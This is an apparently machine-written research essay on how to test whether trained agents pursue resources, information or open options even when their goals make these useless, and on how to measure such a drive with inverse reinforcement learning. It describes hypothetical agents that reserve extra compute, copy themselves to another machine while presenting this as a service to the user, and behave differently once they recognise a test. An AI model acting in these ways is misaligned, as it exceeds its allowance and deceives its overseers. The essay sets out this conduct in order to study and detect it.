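# Testing trained agents for leftover drives with goals that make resource gathering useless or costly

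## Resources as means, and whether a trained agent comes to want them

A residual drive is an artificial agent's tendency to pursue something useful for most goals, such as resources, information or open options, whatever its current goal, even when doing so does not serve that goal. An agent trained on many goals usually becomes good at gathering resources, because gathering helped with most of them. It may gather only when its current goal calls for it, or it may have learned to seek resources whatever its goal. These two kinds of agent behave the same way as long as resources are useful. Researchers can tell them apart by giving the agent goals that were absent from training, under which resources are useless or costly to get, and measuring how much it still gathers.

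The answer affects whether people can keep a capable agent harmless by giving it harmless goals. A modest goal leads to modest resource gathering if the agent gathers resources to serve that goal, but the choice of goal offers much less protection if the agent has a drive to gather them.

### Rewards, policies and goals

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, give the standard account. At each time step the agent is in a *state*, its current situation, and chooses an *action*. The environment responds with a number, the *reward*, and a new state. The agent's *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s; in most current agents a neural network computes it. Training changes the network so as to raise the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting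 for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1.

Reward shapes the network during training. Afterwards, the network keeps choosing actions whether or not it receives any reward. A high return in training therefore shows that the policy did well on the training tasks, but not what it will pursue elsewhere.

A *goal-conditioned agent* has a policy π(a|s,g), which takes a description of the current goal g as well as the state s, so one network can pursue many goals. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes training in which each episode begins with a randomly drawn starting state and goal. The goal stays fixed until the episode ends, and the network receives it with the state at every step. Each goal has its own reward function, r_g. The same agent might have to fetch a red ball in one episode and a blue cup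 in the next.

A *held-out goal* is one that the agent receives only at test, never in training. Such goals are informative only if the agent can understand them. According to the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Schaul and colleagues showed in 2015 that a single network trained across goals can generalize well to new ones. That is encouraging, but it has to hold for the agent and goals being tested. An agent that misreads a new goal may repeat what it did in training.

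### Why the same means serve most goals

An agent might be placed in a house with a hall and four locked rooms, all of which open with one key found in the hall. Its goal involves an object that is equally likely to be in the hall or in any of the rooms. Someone who doesn't know the goal can predict that the agent will need the key and be right four times out of five. Klissarov and colleagues use keys and doorways as examples of bottlenecks, small sets of states that an agent must pass through to reach a much larger region.

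The key is a *convergent means*, something useful for most goals. Information is another, since a map of the house helps in finding nearly any object. Keeping options open is a third, for instance by not stepping through a door that locks behind you.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this for agents that act optimally. They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it best to keep a range of options available. They define power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and measure it by how well the best policy can do from a given state, averaged over possible reward functions. Suppose each place has a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent can settle in one place for good. Its expected reward is 1/2 if only one place is available and 2/3 if it can pick the better of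 two. The same calculation for the house, ignoring walking time, gives 1/2 without the key and 5/6 with it.

The proof swaps rewards between two regions, each reached by a different path. The larger region contains a copy of everything in the smaller one, and something more. Whenever an assignment of rewards makes the smaller region the better choice, swapping the rewards of matching places makes the larger region the better choice. So among all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards over the places, at least as many favor the larger region as favor the smaller one.

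Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about the environment. The paper finds that an agent with randomly generated final goals will more likely than not choose an option that keeps all the prospects of the alternative and adds others. Free information is such an option, because the agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. Survival is another, with some idealization, because an agent that survives can still do nothing. Tarsney also finds that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and that in many of them no ranking of the options by power is enough to predict what an agent will do without some knowledge of its goals.

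These results concern agents that choose the best action for their goals, and Turner and colleagues note that learned policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal. The results also hold only for *most* goals. If a reward function gives reward only in a dead end, for example, walking into the dead end is optimal. In the house, the key is useless if the object is lying in the hall. An optimal agent would not pursue the means in such cases, but whether a trained agent would is an open question.

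### Turner's argument and Gwern's reply

Alexander Turner, the first author of the 2021 theorems, has since argued that trained agents may well keep seeking power even when their goal gives them no reason to. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and with little supervision, and training will strengthen whatever behavior completes them. Many tasks involve gaining some form of power, such as money, access or computing time, so training will repeatedly reinforce power-seeking. Turner argues that the circuits strengthened this way will probably give weight to gaining power for its own sake, in addition to any reasoning about what the user's task needs. In a shorter statement of the argument, Turner claims only a fair chance of this.

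The first signs might be small. Turner imagines an agent that regularly reserves slightly more computing time than its experiments need. In a stronger form, an agent would copy itself to another machine as a precaution and explain this as a service to the user.

Ordinary feedback may not determine whether such a drive forms. An agent that gathers resources only for the assigned task takes the same actions in training as one that also wants them for their own sake, so trainers reward both, whether they reward good results or work that looks sound. Turner's argument therefore gives a reason to expect a residual drive, and a reason why good performance in training cannot rule one out. It does not show that a drive will form, because reinforcement could just as well strengthen a circuit that checks the goal first and gathers resources only if they help.

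The writer Gwern replied that this looked no different from the familiar instrumental reasoning. An agent given varied tasks by many users should keep reserves even if it cannot say what it will use them for, just as people have good reason to buy insurance even though it usually pays out nothing. Turner had predicted that agents would be easier to steer toward power than toward other goals, and that outside their training conditions they would seek power in ways that served no larger plan. Gwern thought a flexible, capable agent would fit both predictions anyway, since much of what such agents do is follow useful rules of thumb.

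Gwern also argued that deliberation has to end at some level. When a muscle contracts in response to a signal, no deliberation is involved at that level, but the movement is still a means to something. Similarly, an agent may gather resources instrumentally even if some component of its network simply pushes toward them. Another commenter relayed Turner's answer, which was that the claim concerns the agent as a whole. On this view, the circuits are not little agents with desires, and the behavior they produce is not a step in a wider plan. Gwern did not find this answer clear, and the exchange ended there.

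Part of the disagreement is about words, and it could remain so for an agent whose resources might always turn out to be useful. It becomes a question of fact once an agent has a goal that resources cannot help with, now or later, and has enough information to tell. Instrumental reasoning then gives the agent no reason to gather resources, but a drive to gather them still would. Gwern's insurance example shows what a careful experiment has to exclude. If the locked rooms might matter in a minute, picking up the key is simply prudent. Some agents trained on a single goal gather more than they need, but over-gathering under one goal cannot show that the tendency persists when the goal changes.

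An agent could also acquire a drive from the reward itself, if designers reward it for useful intermediate steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can turn out, using an example with three states: a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1, and a final state with a large reward M. The agent can reach the final state only through the intermediate one, and after each visit to the final state it spends a long time back in the common state. The best policy keeps moving toward the final state despite the small negative reward on the way.

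Suppose the training reward wrongly assigns M/20 to the intermediate state. If the wait in the common state is long enough, the agent earns more of this reward by staying in the intermediate state forever. Its true average reward is then −1, the lowest any policy can get. The example shows that an attachment to a means can be small relative to the goal and still displace it completely. It does not show that every slight attachment has this effect, because it depends on the agent being able to collect reward from the means without interruption but reach the end only rarely.

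### Competence, habit and drive

Taking a key it does not need does not by itself show that an agent has a drive. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) distinguish a machine's abilities (what it can do when the situation calls for it) from its dispositions (what it does when its abilities are intact). Skill at finding keys is an ability. An agent has *conditional competence* if it uses such a skill only when the current goal calls for it.

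Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions, which are chosen for their expected outcome, from habits, which a familiar situation triggers whatever the outcome is now worth. To tell them apart, experimenters train a person or animal to earn some outcome and then make the outcome worthless. An action that continues after that is a habit, since a goal-directed action would stop.

A *residual drive*, like a habit, influences behavior whether or not the means serves the goal. But the drive is directed at the means itself, so an agent with a drive toward keys should find its way to a key in an unfamiliar place, using moves it never practiced for that purpose. A habit lacks this flexibility because it depends on the situation that triggers it.

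The house example shows why training alone cannot distinguish these agents. Suppose every training goal names an object behind a locked door. The agent receives 10 points for reaching the object and loses 1 point per step. Fetching the key takes four steps and reaching the object takes three more, so the return is 3, ignoring the discount. An agent with conditional competence fetches the key because the goal requires it. An agent with a habit fetches it because the table is in view, and an agent with a drive fetches it because it is a key. All three score 3 in every episode, so the reward does not favor any of them. If some training goals had named objects in the hall, needless trips for the key would have lowered the return, and training would have favored checking the goal first.

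In the test, the object is in the hall, three steps away. Walking straight to it earns 7 points. Collecting the key first adds four steps and lowers the return to 3. The predictions now differ, assuming the agent understands the goal and any drive is strong enough to outweigh the lost points.

| | Object behind a locked door | Object in the hall, key on its usual table | Object in the hall, key in an unfamiliar corner |
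|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional competence | Takes the key | Leaves the key | Leaves the key |
| Habit | Takes the key | Takes the key | Leaves the key, or walks to the empty table |
| Residual drive | Takes the key | Takes the key | Goes to the corner and takes the key |

The middle column identifies conditional competence, but separating a habit from a drive requires the unfamiliar corner. A real network may also combine these patterns, for example by usually checking the goal but reaching for the key anyway when it is close.

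### The test

An experimenter trains a goal-conditioned agent on goals for which obtaining some means raises the return, stops its learning, and then gives it held-out goals. In a *useless condition*, the means adds nothing to the return. For instance, two equally short routes might lead to the object, with the key lying on one of them. An agent with conditional competence has no reason to prefer that route, so it should take it about half the time over many mirrored layouts. In a *costly condition*, obtaining the means lowers the return, as the four-step detour does, so an agent with conditional competence should leave the key where it is. The experimenter records how often the agent obtains the means and its *regret*, which is the return of the best possible policy minus the agent's return. The needless trip in the house gives a regret of 4 points. Gathering above these levels, over many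 held-out goals and in situations unlike those of training, is evidence of a residual drive, though a formal definition must still specify how much gathering counts and how to express the drive's strength.

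## How a goal-independent drive is defined and measured

Measuring a residual drive requires a quantity that stays fixed while the agent's goals change. Inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from behavior, offers one. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who watches one person carry out many tasks. Each task has its own reward, such as a reward for parking a car. The person also brings the same general preferences to every task, such as courtesy toward other drivers. In the model, the person always behaves optimally for the sum of the two:

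Y = θ* + R

Here R is the task reward, which the observer knows, and θ* is the person's own reward, which the observer wants to find. Both assign a number to every state. The environment and R may change from task to task, but θ* stays the same.

The model carries over to a goal-conditioned agent if R is the reward for its current goal and θ* is whatever it pursues in addition. For an agent with conditional competence, θ* has the same value in every state, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. For an agent with a residual drive toward keys, θ* is higher in the state where it picks up a key than in an otherwise similar state. That difference, d, is the strength of the drive. It is measured in units of task reward, so d is also the most return the agent would give up for one key. The model requires only that the agent act as if it received θ* as a reward, not that its network contain a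 number for θ*.

### Why one task cannot identify the drive

An agent that needs a key to reach its goal would fetch it whether d were 0 or 0.5. In general, behavior that is optimal in one task is optimal for infinitely many choices of θ*. One is always θ* = −R, because the two rewards then cancel and every policy is optimal. The choices of an agent that acts partly at random give more information, because their probabilities depend on how much better one action is than another. But Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) explain in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even exact probabilities from one environment leave one number undetermined for every state.

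Several tasks can remove nearly all of this ambiguity. Amin and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that two candidates, θ and θ′, lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task if and only if they differ by the same constant in every state. Adding a constant to every state changes the return of every policy equally, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the difference is not constant, an experimenter can construct a task that separates the candidates. Setting R = −θ′ makes an agent with θ′ indifferent between all policies, while an agent with θ receives different total rewards in at least two states. The experimenter starts the agent in the worse of these two states and lets it either stay or move permanently to the better one. The agent with θ must move, while the agent with θ′ may do either.

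Because the constant remains undetermined, a key's value can be measured only relative to some reference state. The proof also assumes that every policy spends the same total time in the environment. If an episode ended at the exit, a constant reward in every state would give the agent a reason to delay leaving. To avoid this, the analysis treats the exit as a state where the agent stays forever.

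Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, tested the same additive model on simulated robot arms. They trained agents on a task reward plus a shared reward for moving the arm at a set speed, then tried to recover the shared reward from the agents' behavior. The reward they recovered from a single task correlated at only 0.18 with the true one. When they used several different tasks, the correlation on a new task was 0.88. When they varied only the target within one task, new agents trained on the recovered reward came close to the set speed for new targets but reached at most half of it in other tasks. The researchers added the shared reward themselves, so the experiment supports the recovery method but does not show whether such a reward forms on its own.

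Varying the goals helps only if it affects the choice being tested. If every policy picks up the key at the same moment, changing R cannot reveal how much the agent values the key. Amin and colleagues also study a setting in which the observer does not choose the tasks. The observer can then limit the number of wrong predictions, but may never identify θ*. An ordinary set of held-out goals may therefore reveal little about a drive, because few of them will require a trade-off between the key and something else the agent values.

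### Finding the drive by binary search

When the observer can choose the tasks, Theorem 1 of Amin and colleagues gives a fast method for estimating θ*. It assumes θ* lies between −1 and 1 and fixes θ* at 0 in a reference state. From any other state s, the agent has two actions: stay in s forever, or move to the reference state and stay there forever. The observer chooses the task reward R(s) and sets the task reward of the reference state to 0. Staying is then worth θ*(s) + R(s) per step and leaving is worth 0. If the agent stays, θ*(s) is at least −R(s), and if it leaves, θ*(s) is at most −R(s).

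Each answer lets the observer halve the range of possible values. Suppose the true value of the key state is 0.15:

| Task reward for staying with the key | Agent's choice | Remaining range for θ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays | 0 to 1 |
| −0.5 | Leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
| −0.25 | Leaves | 0 to 0.25 |
| −0.125 | Stays | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| −0.1875 | Leaves | 0.125 to 0.1875 |

After k tasks the range has width 2/2^k, so its midpoint is within 1/2^k of the true value. Reaching an accuracy of ε therefore takes about log₂(1/ε) tasks, which matches the O(log(1/ε)) bound in the theorem. Seven tasks are enough for an accuracy of 0.01. The number of tasks does not grow with the number of states, because each task can adjust the reward of every state at once and the observer sees what the agent does in each one.

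An experimenter can run the same search by changing the layout instead of the reward. Suppose reaching an exit gives a reward of 1, each step subtracts 0.02, and fetching a useless key adds n steps to the route. The agent reaches the exit either way, so the exit's value cancels out of the comparison. Ignoring the discount, fetching the key subtracts 0.02n from the total the agent is maximizing and adds d to it. An optimal agent takes the key if d is greater than 0.02n and leaves it if d is smaller.

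Suppose the agent takes a detour of 6 extra steps but not one of 10. Taking the first shows that d is at least 6 × 0.02 = 0.12, and refusing the second shows that d is at most 10 × 0.02 = 0.20. The agent therefore values the key at 12 to 20 percent of the exit. The natural next test is a detour of 8 steps, which carries a total penalty of 0.16. On a grid where the agent moves only up, down, left and right, every detour adds an even number of steps, so a finer measurement would need a different penalty per step.

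Regret alone would be a misleading measure of this agent's drive. The agent loses 0.12 when the key is 6 steps away and nothing when the key is 10 steps away, although its drive is the same in both cases.

### When the agent chooses partly at random

Many trained agents sample their actions, and the same agent may take the key in one episode and leave it in the next. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, describe a common model of such choices, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected return. At a fork where the agent either takes the key or leaves it, the two returns differ by d − c, where c is the cost of the key. The model then becomes

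P(take) = σ(β(d − c)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The number β measures how consistently the agent picks the option with the higher return. At β = 0 it picks either option with equal probability, and at a very high β it almost always picks the higher-return one.

A single pickup rate cannot determine d, because it gives one equation with two unknowns. Suppose an agent takes the key in 20 percent of episodes when the detour costs 0.12. It might have a moderate drive and choose consistently, or have no drive and choose carelessly. These two possibilities would produce different pickup rates at other detour costs.

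| Extra steps | Cost | No drive (d = 0, β = 11.6) | Drive (d = 0.10, β = 69.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 28% | 80% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 9% | 0.1% |

The *break-even cost* is the cost at which the agent takes the key half the time. P(take) equals 1/2 exactly when c = d, whatever the value of β. The break-even cost is 0 for the first agent, which is only careless, and 0.10 for the second, which has a drive. The pickup rate at 6 steps does not distinguish the two.

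This estimate also depends less than others on the exact formula. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who wrongly assumes the exponential rule will still infer the correct optimal policies, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. To infer the correct ranking of all policies, the observer can be wrong only about β. The break-even cost is the cost at which the agent's more likely choice switches, so estimating it requires only the first, weaker condition.

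The estimate requires that the agent respond to the cost. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports bargaining games in which twelve language models accepted or rejected a series of offers. Only one model placed its acceptance threshold where the payoffs required. Three had no threshold, and one of these accepted 10 points in all 540 games in which rejecting would have brought a guaranteed 40. An average acceptance rate would not have distinguished a preference from a failure to respond to the cost.

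The detour test allows a similar check. An agent with d = 0.16 should be indifferent to a detour of 8 extra steps when the penalty per step is 0.02, and to one of 4 extra steps when the penalty is 0.04. If it is still indifferent at 8 steps after the penalty doubles, it is responding to distance or some other feature of the layout, and 0.16 does not measure its drive.

*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) applies the break-even measure to language models. It offers them money to accept inconveniences such as waiting or pain, then fits a logistic curve to their answers. For a painful stimulus at half the tolerance threshold, four models began to accept at between €1 and €5, while GPT-4o began to accept only at almost €150. Mixtral refused every sum up to the €1,000 maximum, so it had no break-even point in the range tested. Similarly, if an agent takes a key at every cost offered, the test gives only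 a lower bound on d.

Random choice also makes the search slower, since one refusal no longer rules out a value. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, compare this kind of search to finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. The number of trials grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate values, but with the inverse square of the tolerance. For 20 detour lengths and a tolerance of 10 percentage points around one half, the main term of their formula comes to about 150 trials, which is easy to run in a simulation. An experimenter with access to the network may not need to count pickups. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) takes the strength of each option directly from a language model's output scores, and the same approach would work at a fork where the agent's network outputs a probability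 for each path.

### Why a free key reveals little

An agent could pick up every useless key that costs nothing without having any drive toward keys, because taking such a key and leaving it are both optimal for an agent with no drive. In the binary search, this is the tie at R = 0. If the agent stays, the observer learns only that θ* is not negative.

An agent's bias toward keys can count as evidence of a drive only if it exceeds a baseline. Showing each layout and its mirror image cancels a preference for left or right, but not a preference for corridors that contain something. A better baseline is a *neutral object* that resembles the key and lies in the same place but was never useful in training. If the agent chooses the key's corridor 70 percent of the time and the neutral object's corridor 65 percent of the time, only the difference of 5 percentage points can reflect a drive toward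 keys.

Even this difference mainly shows the direction of the drive. At zero cost the formula gives P(take) = σ(βd), so a weak drive in a consistent agent and a strong drive in an inconsistent one can produce the same rate. A free key is useful for detecting drives too weak to make the agent take even the smallest detour, but measuring a drive's strength requires a key that is costly to take.

A neutral object also helps when keys are costly. If an agent tends to enter side corridors whatever they contain, its break-even cost will be above zero for any object. Suppose it breaks even at 0.16 for the key and 0.05 for the neutral object. The difference, 0.11, is a better estimate of the drive toward keys than 0.16.

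### Where a trained agent departs from the model

Amin and colleagues assume that the person behaves optimally, which few trained networks do. Random choices are the easiest departure from optimality to account for. Systematic errors are harder, because an observer who assumes optimal behavior will interpret every mistake as a preference. Skalse and Abate prove that a method that assumes strict optimality is not robust to any error in that assumption. Habits also violate the model, because a habitual action does not depend on the sum of θ* and R.

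The agent must also pursue the R that the experimenter wrote down. A person can usually confirm what the task is, but a network may misinterpret a held-out goal. If it treats "reach the exit" as "unlock the exit", it will fetch the key to achieve the wrong goal, and the experimenter will mistake this for a goal-independent drive. The discount factor causes a smaller version of this problem. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a direct path of ten steps, six extra steps also delay the exit reward, which raises the total loss of reward from 0.12 to about 0.16.

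The model also assumes that the agent knows what its actions will do, but an agent that has only seen keys open doors may expect a useless key to open one too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that past behavior may not be enough to determine what an agent believes about a changed environment. In its example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients, then receives patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has observed but imply different treatments for the new patients. Similarly, an agent might fetch a useless key because of a drive or because of a mistaken belief. Bellot and colleagues also find that predictions become firmer when the changed condition was already common in training, which is a reason to let agents encounter some useless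 keys before the test.

Amin and colleagues assume that θ* is the same in every task, but for a trained agent this needs to be tested. Researchers can do so by estimating d separately under each held-out goal. Similar break-even costs under many goals would be evidence of a goal-independent drive. A break-even cost of 0.16 under one goal and 0 under all the others would suggest that something about that goal is responsible. The estimates also need to be consistent with one another. No fixed θ* can describe an agent that prefers a key to a coin, a coin to a shorter path, and a shorter path to the key.

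*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) raises another difficulty, mainly for capable agents. Methods of inferring rewards assume that an agent behaves the same whether or not someone is collecting data. An agent that recognizes a test could leave the key alone during the test but take it at other times, and the measured d would then be too low.

The measurement is still useful despite these problems, but a break-even cost above the baseline shows only that something besides the stated goal is leading the agent to seek the key. Before calling it a drive, researchers need to rule out that the agent misread the goal, has a mistaken belief or is acting out of habit.

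### How a small drive can cause a large loss

In the detour example, an agent with d = 0.16 never gives up more than 0.16 for a key, so its loss per key is limited to that amount. No such limit applies when the agent can collect the value of a means repeatedly. The three-state example of Marklund and colleagues shows how much difference this makes.

The common, intermediate and final states in that example have rewards of 0, −1 and M. At each step, the agent has probability p of leaving the common state. If M = 100 and p = 0.01, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one in each of the others. The agent earns 100 − 1 = 99 per cycle, or about 0.97 per step. The general formula for the best average reward per step, p(M − 1)/(1 + 2p), gives the same result.

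Now suppose the agent values the intermediate state at M/20 = 5 instead of its true reward of −1, so d = 6. By its own valuation, the agent gets 5 per step if it stays in the intermediate state and 105/102, or about 1.03, if it keeps cycling. It therefore stays, and its true average reward falls from 0.97 to −1.

The change is also abrupt. An agent that values the intermediate state at slightly less than 0.99 behaves perfectly, but one that values it at slightly more stays there forever. Whether a drive causes this failure also depends on the environment. A value of M/20 causes it only if p is below 1/19. At p = 1/15, a cycle takes 17 steps and cycling is worth about 6.2 per step to the agent, so it keeps moving despite its drive.

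Marklund and colleagues trace such errors to a confusion between the reward of a state and its *value*, the future reward it makes possible. In the example with M = 100 and p = 0.01, the intermediate state has a low reward but almost as high a value as the final state, because the final state comes next. A training reward that is about 98 percent true reward and slightly more than 2 percent value is enough to keep the agent in the intermediate state. They also show how this mixture can arise when a system learns a reward function from human choices. People often prefer a short sequence of events because it ends somewhere promising, and a common learning method attributes that preference to immediate reward.

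In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. One agent trained on a learned reward function stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the function rewarded it for getting there. This shows that the loss in the three-state example can occur in a trained agent. Because the agent was following a faulty training reward, the case is not evidence that a drive forms when the training reward is correct.

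A test with one key per episode can measure d, but it can greatly understate the harm the drive would do where keys keep appearing. Estimating that harm also requires a condition in which the agent can keep collecting keys.

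## Designing goals under which resources, exploration and open options do not pay

A key is useless for a goal only if picking it up does nothing to improve the best policy. The agent must also be able to tell that the key is useless from its observations and the goal it is given. Experimenters can ensure much of this in advance by choosing suitable goals. They pick a means, such as a key, train the agent on a set of goals, most of which need it, and hold out goals that don't. Before the test, they compute the best policy for each held-out goal and confirm that it never seeks the means.

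### The construction

A test designer who chooses a means, such as a key, must also decide which event counts as obtaining it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses grid worlds in which an agent picks up a key automatically by entering its square, so an agent that happens to cross the square on its way to the exit counts as having taken the key. Making pickup a separate action avoids this.

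Most training goals should require the means being tested, such as keys, so that the agent becomes good at obtaining them. It is harder to decide how many goals that don't require them to include. If there are none, it would be unsurprising if the agent kept fetching keys in the test, but including many teaches the agent to check whether its goal requires keys before fetching them.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares a true goal with a proxy goal, which here would be the true goal plus a bonus for keys. A *distinguishing situation* is one in which pursuing the proxy can lead to worse results under the true goal. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and at most 1 percent of training situations are distinguishing, the paper's first theorem implies that a policy can pursue the proxy everywhere and still come within 0.01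 of the best average return. Training that stops slightly short of the optimum may produce such a policy.

In their experiments, a simulated mouse learned to move through randomly generated mazes. With ordinary training, it kept pursuing the proxy in two environments until about 10 percent of the training mazes distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. In a third environment, about 1 percent was enough. No single share is right for every test, so experimenters should report the share they used and, if possible, train several agents with different shares. A drive that persists after a tenth of the training goals penalized it is more striking than one that training never discouraged.

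The agent must also be able to achieve the held-out goals. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists one agent's success rates on hundreds of goals in Craftax, a survival and crafting game. After a billion steps of training, the agent obtained a wooden pickaxe in 98 percent of attempts and a stone one in 87 percent, but it never achieved several goals involving ice elementals. An agent's behavior under a goal it cannot achieve is little evidence of a drive, because it may wander and pick things up only because it does not know what else to do. Experimenters can train a second agent on the held-out goals too and keep only the goals that it achieves reliably.

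The last two steps require two calculations for each held-out goal. Let V_with be the best return among policies that obtain the means, and V_without the best return among policies that never do. Their difference is the cost of the means:

c = V_without − V_with

The means is needed if c is negative, useless if c is 0 and costly if c is positive. In the house example, with the object in the hall, V_without is 7 and V_with is 3, so taking the key loses the agent 4 points. Finding one optimal path is not enough, because when two paths tie, a program may return the one without the key without showing that the other is just as good.

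These calculations are easy in a small grid world. The experimenter finds the shortest route to the exit that avoids the key and the shortest one that passes through it. Arghal and colleagues compute optimal paths with A*, a standard search algorithm, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues use graph search to find the highest possible return in each maze. In a larger world, experimenters may have to use the best return seen so far as an estimate of the highest possible return. This estimate can be badly wrong when good attempts are rare. One of the training methods in the mouse experiments went wrong because of such estimates, in an environment where the mouse had to collect keys and open chests.

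### A worked example: the Trip MDP

*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem small enough to work through by hand, called the Trip MDP. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a formal description of an environment with states, actions and rewards. A traveler arrives in a new city and wants coffee, food or both. The traveler can go straight to the best coffee place, which serves no food, or to the best restaurant, which serves no good coffee. Researching the city first carries a small penalty but gives access to five more places that serve both.

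Two numbers describe each place, one for its coffee and one for its food. The coffee place is [1, 0] and the restaurant is [0, 1]. The other five have the form [cos θ, sin θ], with θ at 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees. The traveler's taste is another pair of numbers, w = [cos α, sin α], so α is 0° for someone who wants only coffee and 45° for someone who wants coffee and food equally. The reward for visiting a place is

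w₁ × coffee + w₂ × food

There is no discount, and research has the features [−ε, −ε], so it lowers the return by ε(w₁ + w₂). With ε = 0.05, a traveler with equal tastes gets 0.71 by going straight to either place. After research, the traveler can visit the place at 45°, which gives a reward of 1, but research lowers the return by 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.07, leaving 0.93. A traveler who wants only coffee gets 1 by going directly and 0.95 after research.

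| Taste | Return without research | Return after research | Cost of research, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and food equally (45°) | 0.71 | 0.93 | −0.22 |
| Leaning toward coffee (30°) | 0.87 | 0.93 | −0.07 |
| Mostly coffee (15°) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Coffee alone (0°) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Research increases the agent's reward only for tastes between about 22° and 68°. Borsa and colleagues trained agents on coffee alone and food alone, then tested them on the whole range of mixtures to see whether they could generalize to new tastes. A test for a residual drive reverses this split by training the agent on mixed tastes, where research increases reward, and then testing it on coffee alone, where research has no benefit and reduces reward by 0.05.

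An experimenter might draw nine tenths of the training tastes from between 25° and 65° and the rest from around 75°, where the traveler wants mostly food and research lowers the agent's reward by 0.03. This gives the agent weak evidence that research does not always help, since always researching would lose it only about 0.003 per episode on average. The agent still never encounters a taste close to coffee alone.

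In the test, an agent with conditional competence goes straight to the coffee place. Researching first and then going to the coffee place gives a return of 0.95 and suggests that the agent understood the taste but researched anyway. Researching first and then going to the place at 45° gives only 0.66 and suggests that the agent treated the new taste like the ones it knew.

The example does not separate exploration from keeping options open, because research lets the traveler reach seven places instead of two. An agent that keeps researching may be attracted to the extra options rather than the information. To test exploration alone, an experimenter could make all seven places available from the start and have research reveal only what each one serves.

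### Resources

The simplest way to make a resource useless is to remove the need for it. The goal can name an object in the hall, which the agent can reach without the key, or the experimenter can remove the locked door, as Arghal and colleagues do in one of their grids. In another, they put a key on one of two equally short paths and compare the agent's route with its route through the same grid without the key.

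A test that makes a behaviour useless should not change anything else that affects whether the agent chooses it. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) do this in *Instrumental Choices*, which tests language-model agents on office and computing tasks. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget. The rules permit the shortcut in two versions, but it helps with the task in only one. If the useless shortcut had also been forbidden, agents might have used it less because it was forbidden, not because it was useless.

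Another method is to supply more of the resource than the agent can use. In one environment from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, each chest takes a key to open. Agents train in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, where every key is useful, and are then tested in mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, where a fourth key is useless. This shows whether the agent stops gathering once it has enough, which an all-or-nothing test cannot show. But the agent has to track how many keys it holds and how many chests remain, and a failure to count would look like a drive to gather keys.

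The episode can also end before the resource becomes useful. In the house, fetching the key and reaching an object behind a locked door takes seven steps, so the key is worthless if the episode ends after six. The agent needs to see how much time is left and to have trained on episodes of different lengths. Otherwise it has good reason to fetch the key in case the episode lasts longer. The hall should also offer another reward, because without one the agent may lose nothing by fetching the key.

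Experimenters can penalize an agent for picking up a resource such as a key, for carrying it, or for taking a detour to reach it. A pickup penalty doesn't change the route, so experimenters can vary the penalty and the distance separately. A carrying penalty grows with time, so at 0.01 per step, a key picked up 12 steps before the end reduces the return by 0.12. If the agent can drop the key, this penalty also shows whether it keeps holding the key despite losing reward. A detour requires no new kind of reward, so an agent trained with a small penalty per step should take the detour's length into account without further training.

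### Exploration and information

Exploration gains an agent nothing when there is nothing left to discover. Arghal and colleagues tried both fully visible grids and grids where fog hides each square until the agent comes within three squares of it. An experimenter could train an agent in fog and test it on fully visible grids, where entering a side corridor reveals nothing new. If the corridor is a dead end, every step into it also lowers the return.

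The agent must first be able to search efficiently in fog. Arghal and colleagues found that the language model GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly and walked toward dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, made the same mistakes. If an agent navigates like this, extra wandering on a revealed map would not be good evidence of a drive to explore.

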